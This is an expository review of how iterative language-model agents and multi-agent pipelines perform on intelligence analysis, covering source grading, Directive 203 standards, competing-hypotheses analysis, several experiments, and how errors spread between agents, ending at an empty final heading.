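# Iterative reasoning agents in multi-source intelligence analysis: capabilities and reliability

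## What the agents do and what intelligence sources are like

An iterative reasoning agent is software that uses a language model to answer a question in rounds. In each round, or pass, it plans what to look for, searches a collection of documents, reads the results and updates its notes. When it has enough information, it writes its answer. AI companies sell versions that search the web and return a cited report, usually under the name "deep research".

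Intelligence analysis seems to suit iterative reasoning agents because analysts also search, read, revise and write. But an agent that does well on an encyclopedia may do badly on an intelligence corpus, which is the collection of reports, messages, images and records that an analyst uses to answer a decision-maker's question. These items vary widely in origin and reliability. Some are years old, some repeat one another, and an adversary may have planted a few.

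### Kinds of source

*What is Intelligence?*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six kinds of intelligence, sorted by how they are collected. Human intelligence comes from people. Military attachés and debriefers, who work openly, collect most of it, although the public associates it with spies. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted conversations and machine transmissions. Imagery comes from cameras, radar and electro-optical sensors, and geospatial intelligence combines it with geographic data. Measurement and signature intelligence identifies a target by its physical traces. Open-source intelligence is any public information, from newspapers and broadcasts to commercial databases. An assessment that draws on every available kind is called "all-source".

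Agencies also distinguish raw intelligence, which nobody has yet examined thoroughly, from the finished assessments that analysts write. In between, staff decode and translate messages, process images and put human reports into a standard form, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*. A language model that reads text will therefore often work from someone else's translation of an intercept or description of a photograph, which may also contain mistakes.

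### Four difficulties

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably held stocks of chemical ones. All three judgments were wrong. The president appointed the WMD Commission to find out why, and its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) contains an example of each of the main difficulties with intelligence sources.

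Intelligence sources differ in reliability. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who was making it up. He came to the attention of German intelligence at a refugee centre in 1999, according to the National Security Archive. The Commission blamed Defense Department collectors for failing to vet him, and CIA analysts for relying on his stories because they matched what the analysts already believed.

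Information also goes stale. Lacking fresh reporting, analysts started from Iraq's history of using chemical weapons and hiding its programmes. That history was accurate, but the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A report can also stay on file after its source has been discredited. Officials had discredited a different informant as a fabricator almost a year before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations. No uniform rule required anyone to recall his reporting, and it reached both the October assessment and Powell's speech. A search engine that ranks documents by relevance would also have returned it.

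False evidence can deceive analysts, as when reporting that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger rested on forged documents. A less familiar danger is that analysts who expect deception can explain away the truth. Iraq had hidden equipment and papers from inspectors in the early 1990s, and some analysts later took evidence against their theory as a sign that Iraq was hiding things again.

The last difficulty is circular reporting, in which several reports seem independent but trace back to one source. Suppose an informant tells a story to one service, which passes it to two allies, and a newspaper prints a leak. An analyst looking for corroboration will now find four accounts, all of which rest on one informant's claim. The Commission found a version of this problem in the President's Daily Brief, the short articles that the president receives each morning. Repeated reports on one topic, day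 after day, seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source.

### Grading the source and the information

Analysts have a standard way to record some of this. The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence devised in the Second World War and NATO adopted, attaches a letter and a number to each report. The letter grades the source and the number grades the information. The *Admiralty Scale*, a version of the code that software can read, has these labels:

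| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter grade reflects the source's track record, and the number reflects how well the claim fits with everything else on file. In the NATO wording reproduced in Dragos's *STANAG 2511*, an A means "a tried and trusted source". A trusted informant who repeats an implausible rumour might get A5, while a habitual liar whose story other sources confirm gets E1. F and 6 mean that nobody has a basis for a grade, as with a new source, and are not the bottom of the scale. A grade of 1 requires confirmation from a different source, so circular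 reporting can lead to an undeserved 1.

People find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, describe earlier work in which graders mostly chose matching pairs such as B2 or C3, as if the letter determined the number. They also gave graded items to 74 intelligence analysts, who favoured E1 over A5 when asked which information was more likely to be accurate, but A5 when asked which was more trustworthy, even though both questions were about the information. The grades are therefore a useful but noisy signal for an agent that receives them with its documents, and the agent must distinguish the letter, which rates the source, from the number, which rates the information.

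### What Directive 203 asks of an assessment

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standard for finished intelligence analysis. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced a 2007 version, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community. The directive requires analysis to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of "tradecraft", the profession's working methods.

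The directive says analysts should describe whatever affects the quality of the evidence, including the age of the information, possible deception, the source's access and motives, and possible bias. It also encourages a summary of the whole source base that shows which sources matter most to the main judgments. A list of citations alone would not satisfy this, because citations identify where claims came from without showing whether they are credible.

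The directive sets the terms analysts use to express likelihood. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5%, "very unlikely" 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55%, "likely" 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for the judgment is. For example, one can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Kelly and colleagues object that the two are not fully independent, because an estimate of 99% leaves so little room for error that "low confidence" in it makes little sense.

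Analysts must also separate what the sources reported from what they assumed or concluded, and must assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have large effects. When a judgment changes, they should explain what new information or reasoning changed it. They should identify critical information gaps, but may not withhold a difficult judgment just to avoid being wrong. Those last two rules are demanding for an agent, because it has to report what information it lacks and still make a judgment where the evidence allows.

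Checking whether a report meets these rules is difficult. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters applied criteria from the directive to 64 reports on hypothetical problems. Individual raters were unreliable even after training, and the researchers recommended using groups of at least three. A single reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that an agent's report is sound.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

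The directive does not prescribe a method for weighing alternatives. One widely taught method is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), published by the CIA. Heuer was worried about analysts' tendency to pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop looking when it does, even though the same evidence often fits other answers equally well.

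In the book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer has analysts start by listing all the reasonable hypotheses. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing, and draw up a matrix with a row for each item and a column for each hypothesis. They work across each row, asking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that is consistent with all of them has no diagnostic value. Heuer compares it to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The analysts then work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely, no matter how many items support the others.

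This small example uses the Commission's account of Iraq's aluminium tubes. Most US agencies thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. The marks are illustrative and not any agency's own scoring.

| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Consistent (a cover story) | Consistent (the truth) |
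| They matched the size and material of rocket tubes that Iraq had declared in 1996 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Iraq demanded very tight manufacturing tolerances | Consistent | Inconsistent (rockets seemed not to need them) |

The top row can be dropped because a liar and an honest buyer would have said the same thing. Each hypothesis then has one inconsistency, so counting them doesn't show which is more likely. Heuer's next step is to recheck the few items on which the conclusion depends. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group heard that engineers had tightened the tolerances to try to make the rockets more accurate, partly because they feared their superiors. That removes the inconsistency with the rocket hypothesis. Some facts remained unexplained, such as Iraq's acceptance of poorer local tubes for the same rockets, but the group found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.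 Before the war, most agencies had concentrated on whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. They also treated Iraq's explanation as a cover story, and ended up with a theory that, in the WMD Commission's words, "almost could not be disproved".

Heuer advises analysts not to reject deception as a hypothesis until a systematic search has found no evidence of it, because a well-run deception leaves little evidence. The tubes case shows how that advice can mislead analysts if nobody says in advance what would count against the hypothesis.

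There is little evidence that the method improves judgment. Dhami et al. (2019) found its popularity surprising because few experiments had tested it, and noted that it can violate the laws of probability when one hypothesis starts out much more likely than the others. A trial of the version that the UK Cabinet Office teaches found no statistically significant reduction in confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Filling in such a matrix makes an agent's reasoning easier to inspect but does not ensure that it is correct.

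### One agent, step by step

A system from the University of Waterloo shows in detail how an agent loop works. It took part in TREC, a series of shared retrieval tests run by the US standards institute NIST. The 2025 tests included a track called DRAGUN, which gave systems 30 news articles and asked for reports to help readers judge how far to trust each one. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, who organised the track, describe it in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026). The task is similar to intelligence analysis, although news is not secret intelligence, because the system must check an item of uncertain reliability against a large collection.

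In *An Iterative Multi-agent RAG System for the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, Zhang describes the organisers' own entry. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model writes from passages found by a search. The system's "agents" are separate prompts to a language model, each with one job, plus a search engine.

1. **Question.** The system receives an article. The question is always what a reader needs to know to judge its trustworthiness.
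2. **Sub-questions and queries.** The model writes five search queries and a reason for each. One may concern the publisher's reputation, another the origin of a quoted fact.
3. **Retrieved passages.** For each query, a keyword search pulls 1,000 short segments from a fixed collection of web pages. A small neural network rescores them and keeps 20. The language model then picks at most three, preferably from different sources.
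4. **Notes.** The article, the queries and the chosen segments go into a running history, a structured file in the JSON format.
5. **The test for "enough".** The model reads the whole history, under instructions to be sceptical, and decides whether the evidence suffices. If not, it writes down what is missing, and the system returns to step 2 with that feedback. The loop stops after five passes at most.
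6. **Report.** The model first writes ten questions that a careful reader should ask. It then writes a report of up to 250 words, citing up to three segments for each sentence.

The keyword search returns 1,000 segments for each query, but the model can keep at most 75 for its report over five passes, so the choice of segments matters a great deal. The preference for different sources is the closest thing to a safeguard against circular reporting, but two websites can carry the same agency story. No step gives each segment a separate reliability grade. The same model that wrote the queries also judges whether it has enough information, so if it overlooks a line of inquiry when it plans, it may overlook it again when it checks.

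Human assessors scored the reports against lists of questions and expected answers. They weighted the questions by importance, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025). With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, the system scored 0.230 for supporting the expected answers and 0.012 for contradicting them. It rarely contradicted the assessors but left out most of what they wanted. Some of these omissions may have occurred because the collection was years older than the live web the assessors had used in 2025.

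Zhang also noticed that the reports sometimes included statements that the search had found nothing on a question. These statements did not raise the score, so he planned to have the model omit them unless the lack of results was itself informative. That is sensible for a 250-word news guide, but analysts should identify critical gaps in an intelligence assessment, and a model that routinely omits such statements could leave out something the decision-maker needs.

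### What the loop adds to a single search

The simpler alternative is to retrieve once and answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a task of this kind, in which a system can take a fixed ranked list of passages and write a cited answer of up to 400 words. Because the query is set before the system reads any passages, nothing in them can change what it looks for.

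An agent that works in a loop can use what it finds in one pass to decide what to look for in the next. If it finds that an article's key statistic comes from a lobby group, it can then look up who funds the group. An agent might trace four reports back to one informant this way, or find out that a source has since been discredited. A mistake in the first pass can also misdirect later ones.

A language model retains nothing from its previous calls, so the agent's progress between passes exists only as text. The system has to put these notes back into the context, which is the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The Waterloo system stores the retrieved segments themselves, so the model has the original wording when it writes its report. Other designs save space by condensing the material. For instance, a research pipeline from the chip company Cerebras passes its material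 through a series of files and summarises it repeatedly. Condensing lets an agent get through far more material, but later passes may then receive only the model's summary of a document, without the original passage that would reveal an error in it.

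## Three systems tested on mixed intelligence sources

An analyst turns reports into an assessment in roughly four steps: extracting facts from each item, linking facts from different items, proposing an explanation for the links, and judging how likely that explanation is. A language model may be good at some steps and bad at others, so it matters which ones an experiment tested. Three projects from 2024 to 2026 tried models on this kind of work. One used training dossiers about terrorist plots, one measured how much AI helps people, and one monitored posts on X.

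### Dossiers with a hidden plot

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on three exercises popular in analyst training and analytics competitions. Each exercise is a dossier of short field reports in date order, some containing pieces of a plot and the rest included as noise. *Sign of the Crescent* has 41 reports, 25 of them relevant; *Atlantic Storm* has 111, with 65 relevant; and *Manpad* has 50, with 21 relevant. In one sample report, a Middle East expert who works at the Pentagon leaves home for a hardware store and disappears.

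The plot of *Sign of the Crescent* consists of three simultaneous attacks, involving a container ship bound for Boston, an Amtrak train and the New York Stock Exchange. No single report describes it. For this dossier and *Atlantic Storm*, the researchers removed from the official solution whatever the reports stated outright and compared the models' answers with what was left, so a model could not do well just by summarizing the reports.

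In the simplest test, the researchers put as many reports as would fit into the model's context and asked it for the story behind them. When a dossier was too long, they used a random sample of its reports, so the model did not see all the evidence. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2. The models mostly summarised the reports and did not bring out the hidden connections, even when the researchers reworded the prompt.

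### How the evidence trees work

The researchers then gave the models a memory called dynamic evidence trees, which is made up of "dots". An evidential dot holds the information from one report and identifies that report. A hypothesis dot holds a short narrative in which the model connects several other dots. Each hypothesis dot sits above the dots it connects, forming a tree. Each tree is one line of investigation, and the system can keep several going at once.

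Reports enter in date order, much as they would reach an analyst, and each one goes through the same steps:

1. The model condenses the report into an evidential dot.
2. A search that compares texts by meaning finds existing dots that resemble it.
3. The model discards any candidates that it considers irrelevant.
4. If some remain, the program finds the hypotheses above them and gathers all the evidential dots underneath. The model writes a new narrative from these and the new report, which becomes a hypothesis dot.
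5. The program searches again with the new hypothesis dot, in case it connects to another line of investigation.

A dot with no match stays on its own until a later report connects to it. After the last report, the program takes the largest chain of events as its main answer.

The model writes each narrative from the evidential dots instead of repeatedly summarising a summary, so a mistake in one narrative does not automatically pass into the next. Mistakes can still spread in two ways. The model works from its condensed version of each report, so anything it garbled or left out in step 1 stays that way. Step 5 also uses the model's narrative as a search query, so a wrong narrative can retrieve the wrong evidence.

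The trees also lack the main feature of Heuer's matrix, a step that counts evidence against a hypothesis. Yousuf and colleagues want new reports to be able to overturn a hypothesis, but their algorithm only adds and merges dots. Choosing the largest chain favours the story with the most material attached, whereas Heuer favours the one with the fewest inconsistencies. An adversary could make a false chain the largest by planting a series of matching reports.

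### What the trees improved

The table shows two of the measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score measures how well a system separated relevant reports from noise, penalizing both the relevant reports it missed and the irrelevant ones it let in. METEOR compares the wording of the model's narrative with that of the solution. The narrative scores are for GPT-3.5. The "mark everything relevant" row is a calculation from the number of reports in each dossier and assumes the usual form of F1.

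| Measure | Sign of the Crescent | Atlantic Storm | Manpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: grouping reports by similarity, no language model's judgment | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| F1: mark everything relevant | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| F1: evidence trees | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| METEOR: model unaided | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| METEOR: evidence trees | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The trees filtered better than the grouping method, but a system that discarded nothing would have done nearly as well. Yousuf and colleagues call the gain over grouping marginal and attribute this to weak retrieval.

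The trees improved the narratives most on *Atlantic Storm*, the longest dossier. A memory would be expected to help there, because the unaided model could not fit everything into its context. The *Atlantic Storm* score fell to 0.20 when the reports were not condensed. On *Manpad*, the trees lowered the METEOR score, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave their narrative 1 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 3 for the unaided model's.

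Small differences in METEOR mean little here, however. The researchers scored an *Atlantic Storm* narrative at 0.21 against the correct solution and 0.20 against the solution to a different exercise, *Sign of the Crescent*. The scores were close because the two dossiers share so much vocabulary. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, separated the two solutions better, with scores of 0.34 and 0.23.

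In one example, a model with the trees wrote a narrative of *Sign of the Crescent* that mentioned two men arrested in the Netherlands with radioactive traces in their truck, two others who had rented a storage unit with radioactive traces, and the *Holland Queen*, a container ship due in Boston on 29 April. In the solution, the men with the storage unit built a radioactive bomb there and loaded containers that the ship was carrying. The models had extracted the necessary facts, and this one had put them in the same paragraph, but none inferred that the ship might have a dangerous cargo.

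A smaller test had a similar result. A model suggested a connection between two people with similar names when the researchers described only those two, but not after they added two more people to the description.

These results are out of date. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, which led the researchers to suspect a limit common to all such models. But their early tests of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, showed a substantial improvement, and today's models are much stronger still. A more lasting problem is that every dossier in the exercise contains a plot. A model that sees plots everywhere could do well on all three and still overwhelm a real agency with false alarms. A fair test would include some dossiers without a plot.

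### People working with an AI tool

Kruus, Thakur and colleagues are much more optimistic in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (2025). They think AI models are on track to automate strategic analysis that people do now. They expect a single system to combine satellite images, phone-location traces, social media records and written documents, and to answer questions about all of them. They describe the result as a country of "CIA analysts in a data-center", and argue that competition between states will increasingly depend on how capable and cheap their AI models are.

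To test these abilities, they ran what they call a preliminary uplift study. An uplift study compares people who have access to an AI system with people who do not. Assigning people to the two groups at random lets researchers attribute a difference in performance to the AI.

A preliminary study of this kind can make the forecast more plausible, but it cannot establish that the whole job will be automated. It measures people with AI help, while the forecast concerns systems that do the analysis themselves. A person may notice a misread document or reject a silly answer, so a good result for the pair does not show how the system would do alone. An uplift study also needs questions that somebody can mark. Kruus and colleagues classify the "ground truth" questions they expect such systems to answer, a term that normally means questions with a known correct answer. Strategic analysts often face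 questions whose answers nobody can check in time. The correct answer about Iraq's aluminium tubes, for example, became clear only after the war.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Germany that randomly assigned 30 master's students in intelligence and security studies to work with or without the AI functions of a tool called deepCOM. These functions answered questions asked in ordinary language and gave the sources, produced automatic summaries, and highlighted names, places and dates. The other students had the same interface with a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph.

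Both groups used 50 news articles about the release of sarin gas at Khan Shaykhun in Syria on 4 April 2017, which killed at least 86 people. The American, British, French and German governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a store or factory where insurgents kept it. The researchers included news sites that publish in Russian, Arabic and Persian, so the students had to deal with conflicting accounts. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were about something else. All 50 contained "Syria" and "poison gas", which made them hard to tell apart by keyword.

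The students had 25 minutes to answer factual questions, citing at least one source for each answer so that they could not rely on guesses or prior knowledge. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they were in those ratings. The students with AI wrote better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in the sources than the students without AI, which seems right because both groups had the same articles.

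This is good evidence that AI helps people who are short of time, although the study tested only 30 students and compared AI with an old-fashioned search. The experiment switched all the AI functions on or off together, so it does not show which of them helped. Much of the benefit may have come from finding the right articles sooner and having more time to read them. Nitzl and colleagues also warn that AI has limits when information is ambiguous or contradictory.

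### Monitoring posts on X

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, starts from the premise that intelligence work differs from ordinary uses of language models in more than its stakes. It identifies where the models' usual tendencies conflict with the needs of intelligence work and proposes design principles to reduce the harm. The thesis then tests both in a working system that monitors public posts on X without supervision, visualises geopolitical events and analyses them in real time.

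The other experiments contain clear examples of such conflicts. Directive 203 requires analysts to separate what the sources reported from what they concluded themselves. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, found that GPT-4 tended to form hypotheses while it was supposed to be extracting facts. Assessments must also rest on the sources, but when Nitzl and colleagues tried other settings for deepCOM's summaries, the model added too much general knowledge from its training. Even if such additions are true, a reader may think they came from the article and count it as confirmation of something it never mentioned.

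A third conflict concerns data quality. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, points out that generative AI works best with plenty of reliable material, which analysts rarely have for intelligence questions. It also warns that analysts who lean on AI may become less able to think for themselves, which would make them worse at catching its mistakes.

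In the Princeton project, the design of the system affected how well the language model performed, so some of these problems may be fixable through engineering. The system still had trouble with adversarial content and with producing analysis. These two weaknesses can easily combine on X, where anyone can post a false report of an explosion and others can repeat it within minutes, creating circular reporting. If the system then puts the event on a map, the marker may look just as reliable as one for a real event. Even if the model reasoned well, an analysis built on that map would start from a false event.

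### Which steps the tests support

The evidence is strongest for finding and extracting information while a person stays in charge, as in the German experiment, though even then details can get lost. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its results with earlier ones from non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The documents appear to be a version of *Sign of the Crescent* with the names changed, since in both, someone in North Bergen, New Jersey, deposits cheques from another suspect's account.

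The researchers ran GPT-4 in two ways, with a general request for hypotheses and with instructions to follow set steps. They counted how many answer-key items each method covered and how many of those it covered in full detail.

| Method | Facts covered (in full) | Hypotheses covered, out of 15 (in full) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 17 (17) | 4 (4) |
| GPT-4, general request | 6 (0) | 10 (6) |
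| GPT-4, step by step | 9 (5) | 3 (3) |

The crowd workers extracted facts better than GPT-4, which was better at forming hypotheses when it could go straight to them. Part of the gap in facts arose because the general request did not lead the model to list its evidence. But the missing details are ones an investigator would need to check a claim or link it to another report. For example, one extracted fact was that a suspect "has financial ties" to another, without the bank, town and account number given in the answer key.

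Support for linking is weaker. The evidence trees helped with the longest dossier, but the models still failed to connect the radioactive traces with the ship. GPT-4's ten hypotheses show that a model can suggest explanations that people miss. However, the score counts only matches with the answer key, so wrong explanations don't lower it. It is therefore a reasonable test of brainstorming but a poor test of whether the model can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

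None of these experiments shows that a model can safely make the final judgment alone. In the German experiment, the students made the probability estimates, and the Princeton system was weak at producing analysis. *GroundWork* (2026), a more recent tool, is designed to leave the final judgment to a person. In its intelligence scenario, the analyst writes two competing judgments about the next five years, then uses the tool to check both against a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it with worked scenarios and expert comments, which can show whether analysts would find it useful but not whether it would make their judgments more accurate.

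## A team of AI analysts, and errors passed between agents

*Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the analyst's whole job, including the final judgment. Dimyanoglu, who writes the Predictive Defense blog, built a team of AI agents as a weekend project to automate structured analytic techniques, the family of methods that includes analysis of competing hypotheses. These techniques normally take a group of trained people a long time, which private companies can rarely spare. Dimyanoglu concluded that the team of agents did not work, but its design is still useful for seeing where unsupported claims can enter such a system.

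### Six roles and a loop

The team has six roles, arranged roughly in the order of an intelligence agency's own work:

1. **Interviewer.** It asks the customer what they want to know, why, and which decisions depend on the answer. It then writes a main question and a set of sub-questions.
2. **Collection planner.** It has a database of approved sources, each with a trust score. It works out what information each sub-question needs and where to look, without relying too heavily on any one source. The trust scores stay with the information until the final analysis.
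3. **Collector.** It searches those sources and copies out anything that may be relevant, word for word. If they have nothing, it can search the open internet, but it must flag those results as unverified.
4. **Analysis coordinator.** It reads the question and the collected material and chooses suitable techniques.
5. **Analysts.** Each technique has its own agent, and these agents can exchange messages.
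6. **Reporter.** It writes the assessment for the customer, with the conclusion first.

The planner gives the collector instructions on what to look for and where, but not the question behind the search. This guards against confirmation bias, since a collector that has not been given the theory cannot set out to support it.

The analysts start with a broad list of possible scenarios, then try to refute them, weigh the evidence and check their assumptions. If they need evidence that might refute a hypothesis and nobody has collected it, they can ask the collector for it and repeat the analysis. The evidence trees in the earlier experiment had no such step, because they could only add and merge material.

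In principle, the design deals with several of the difficulties of intelligence sources by rating reliability, spreading the search over different sources and keeping the original wording. One weak point is the last step. Dimyanoglu wanted a customer to grasp the main judgment in under 30 seconds without reading through caveats and methodology. A reporter with these instructions might cut the description of evidence quality that analysts are asked to give under Directive 203.

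### How remembered facts can replace evidence

If a customer asks a team like this which Taiwanese organisations Chinese hackers will attack next, the interviewer might write overlapping sub-questions. These waste searches and can return the same article twice, making one source look like two.

The planner might also ask the collector for facts about the future, which no source can supply. A collector can find past attacks or another analyst's forecast, which is a judgment rather than a fact. An experienced collection manager would probably ask instead for China's recent targets and any signs of change.

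If the collector finds very little, the team should report that it lacks the evidence to answer. But the analysts or the reporter could instead draw on the language model's training data, and name hacking groups and targets that appear nowhere in the collected material.

Those names might well be correct. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread through teams of agents, distinguishes factuality errors, which are false statements, from faithfulness errors, which are claims the evidence does not support in a task where the answer has to rest on that evidence. A report that correctly names a Chinese hacking group therefore still contains a faithfulness error if its evidence does not support the name.

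This matters in intelligence work because a remembered fact has no date or source. A group may have disbanded or changed its targets since the model's training ended. The reader also can't grade the claim, and may wrongly assume that the collection supports it. If the model learned the name from old news articles and an analyst later finds the same articles, they will look like independent confirmation, which is a form of circular reporting.

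Ordinary question-answering tests reward the opposite behaviour. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions, counts it as a failure when a model knows the right answer but abandons it for misleading retrieved text. It counts it as a strength when a model ignores irrelevant passages and answers from memory. That is reasonable for a chemistry question with a settled answer, but a model tuned for such tests may also answer from memory when an analyst needs to know that the search found nothing.

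### Why the team's rules might not prevent this

Dimyanoglu's team has trust scores and a rule about verbatim quotation, but a language model may not follow its instructions. The quotation rule also applies only to the collector, while the analysts and the reporter write their own sentences. Only collected items have trust scores, so a name that a model produces from its training data has none, and none of the six roles is responsible for rejecting claims without a score.

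An enforced constraint would be ordinary program code that runs outside the model. For example, the code could require the report to cite a stored passage for every group it names, search that passage for the name, and reject the sentence if the name is missing. This test is crude because a passage can mention a group without supporting the report's claim about it, but it would catch names that appear nowhere in the collection.

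Instructions alone can work when the situation is clear enough. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), a system that searched a user's past conversations correctly declined 99% of questions about things the user had never discussed. It was instructed to say no if the retrieved passages were irrelevant, and their very low search scores gave the model an obvious signal. A search about Taiwan is harder because it will usually return articles about Taiwan and hacking that look relevant, even if none of them answers the question.

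Dimyanoglu's post describes one person's weekend project, which is too little evidence to show whether such teams fail because of their design, their models or the questions they receive. To find out, researchers would have to give the same questions to a single agent, to teams with different models and preferably to human analysts. They would need a larger audit to measure how often research agents invent claims.

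### Measuring errors along a chain

Finding where a team of agents goes wrong requires following individual claims from one agent to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) does this for chains of two and three agents. The first agent answers a prompt on one of ten topics, such as DNA or the Roman Empire. Each later agent receives the prompt and all the earlier answers, and writes a new version. The researchers ran 250 chains of each length, which produced 1,250 answers.

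They split every answer into single factual claims. They compared each claim with a list of reference facts, had a language model judge it as well, and combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1. Their measure of propagation, the amplification factor, is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's:

amplification factor = final hallucination score ÷ initial hallucination score

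A factor above 1 means that errors grew along the chain, and a factor below 1 means that they faded.

| | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, first agent | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Hallucination score, last agent | 0.345 | 0.272 |
| Amplification factor | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Factual accuracy, first agent | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Factual accuracy, last agent | 0.790 | 0.769 |

On average, errors faded, and they faded more in the longer chains. But accuracy also fell slightly. The researchers' record of what happened to individual claims at each handoff helps to explain why:

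| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Persisted | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Grew worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

About half the claims in the table were errors that had been corrected or softened, and roughly a fifth were errors that persisted. Few errors grew worse. However, an agent can also lower the hallucination score by deleting a claim, which leaves the reader with less information and might remove a detail that links two suspects.

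The improvement also depends on which model goes last. Judging from the averages, GPT-5.3 wrote every first answer, DeepSeek-V3 every second and LLaMA-3-70B every third, so the effect of passing an answer along can't be separated from the differences between the models. In a separate test of all six orders, which allows a fairer comparison, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 went last, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. GPT-5.3's accuracy was almost the same in both positions. Earlier drafts therefore seem to help, but less than the main result suggests.

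The topics also make correction easier, because models are trained on a great deal of text about subjects like photosynthesis and can often detect a mistake from that training alone. The average hallucination score was 0.27 for photosynthesis but 0.47 for the Roman Empire and 0.49 for black holes. An agent working on a new intercept would have even less relevant training to draw on. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe planting errors in early answers and running chains of five and seven agents, but they report no results for either.

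### When each agent sees only the last summary

Many teams of agents pass on less than this. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) studies five agents that each receive only the previous agent's summary. Cao and Dou started with claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted, and asked every agent for a "concise verified summary", although none of the agents had any new evidence to verify it with.

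Some chains used the same small model in all five positions, and others used five different models. A repeat of the experiment attached a record to each claim, showing its source, evidence and history, and whether anything supported it. The table shows the results after the fifth agent.

| | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
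| Summaries with the same meaning as the original claim | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Average share of the summary that was unsupported additions | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

Without the record, the agents embellished the claims. In the mixed chain, most of the additions appeared after the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, took over. The models always ran in the same order, so the cause could be a weakness in Mistral or its position in the chain.

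These results differ from those of Jamshidi and colleagues partly because one study compares answers with known facts, while the other compares summaries with an original claim that may be true or false. The agents also had different material. Large models that can see every earlier draft on a familiar topic have a chance to notice a mistake, but a small model with one unsupported sentence has nothing to compare it with.

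The record helped here even though it was only part of the prompt. But these agents only had to restate one claim that already had a record. Dimyanoglu's analysts had the harder job of writing new judgments, and a claim from the model's memory starts with no record.

Recording a claim's source also does not make the claim true. Cao and Dou's system neither verifies nor blocks claims, so a fabricator's story would reach the last agent intact, with its source correctly recorded. Analysts would still have to assess that source, but they would at least know which one it was.

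### What a checker can detect

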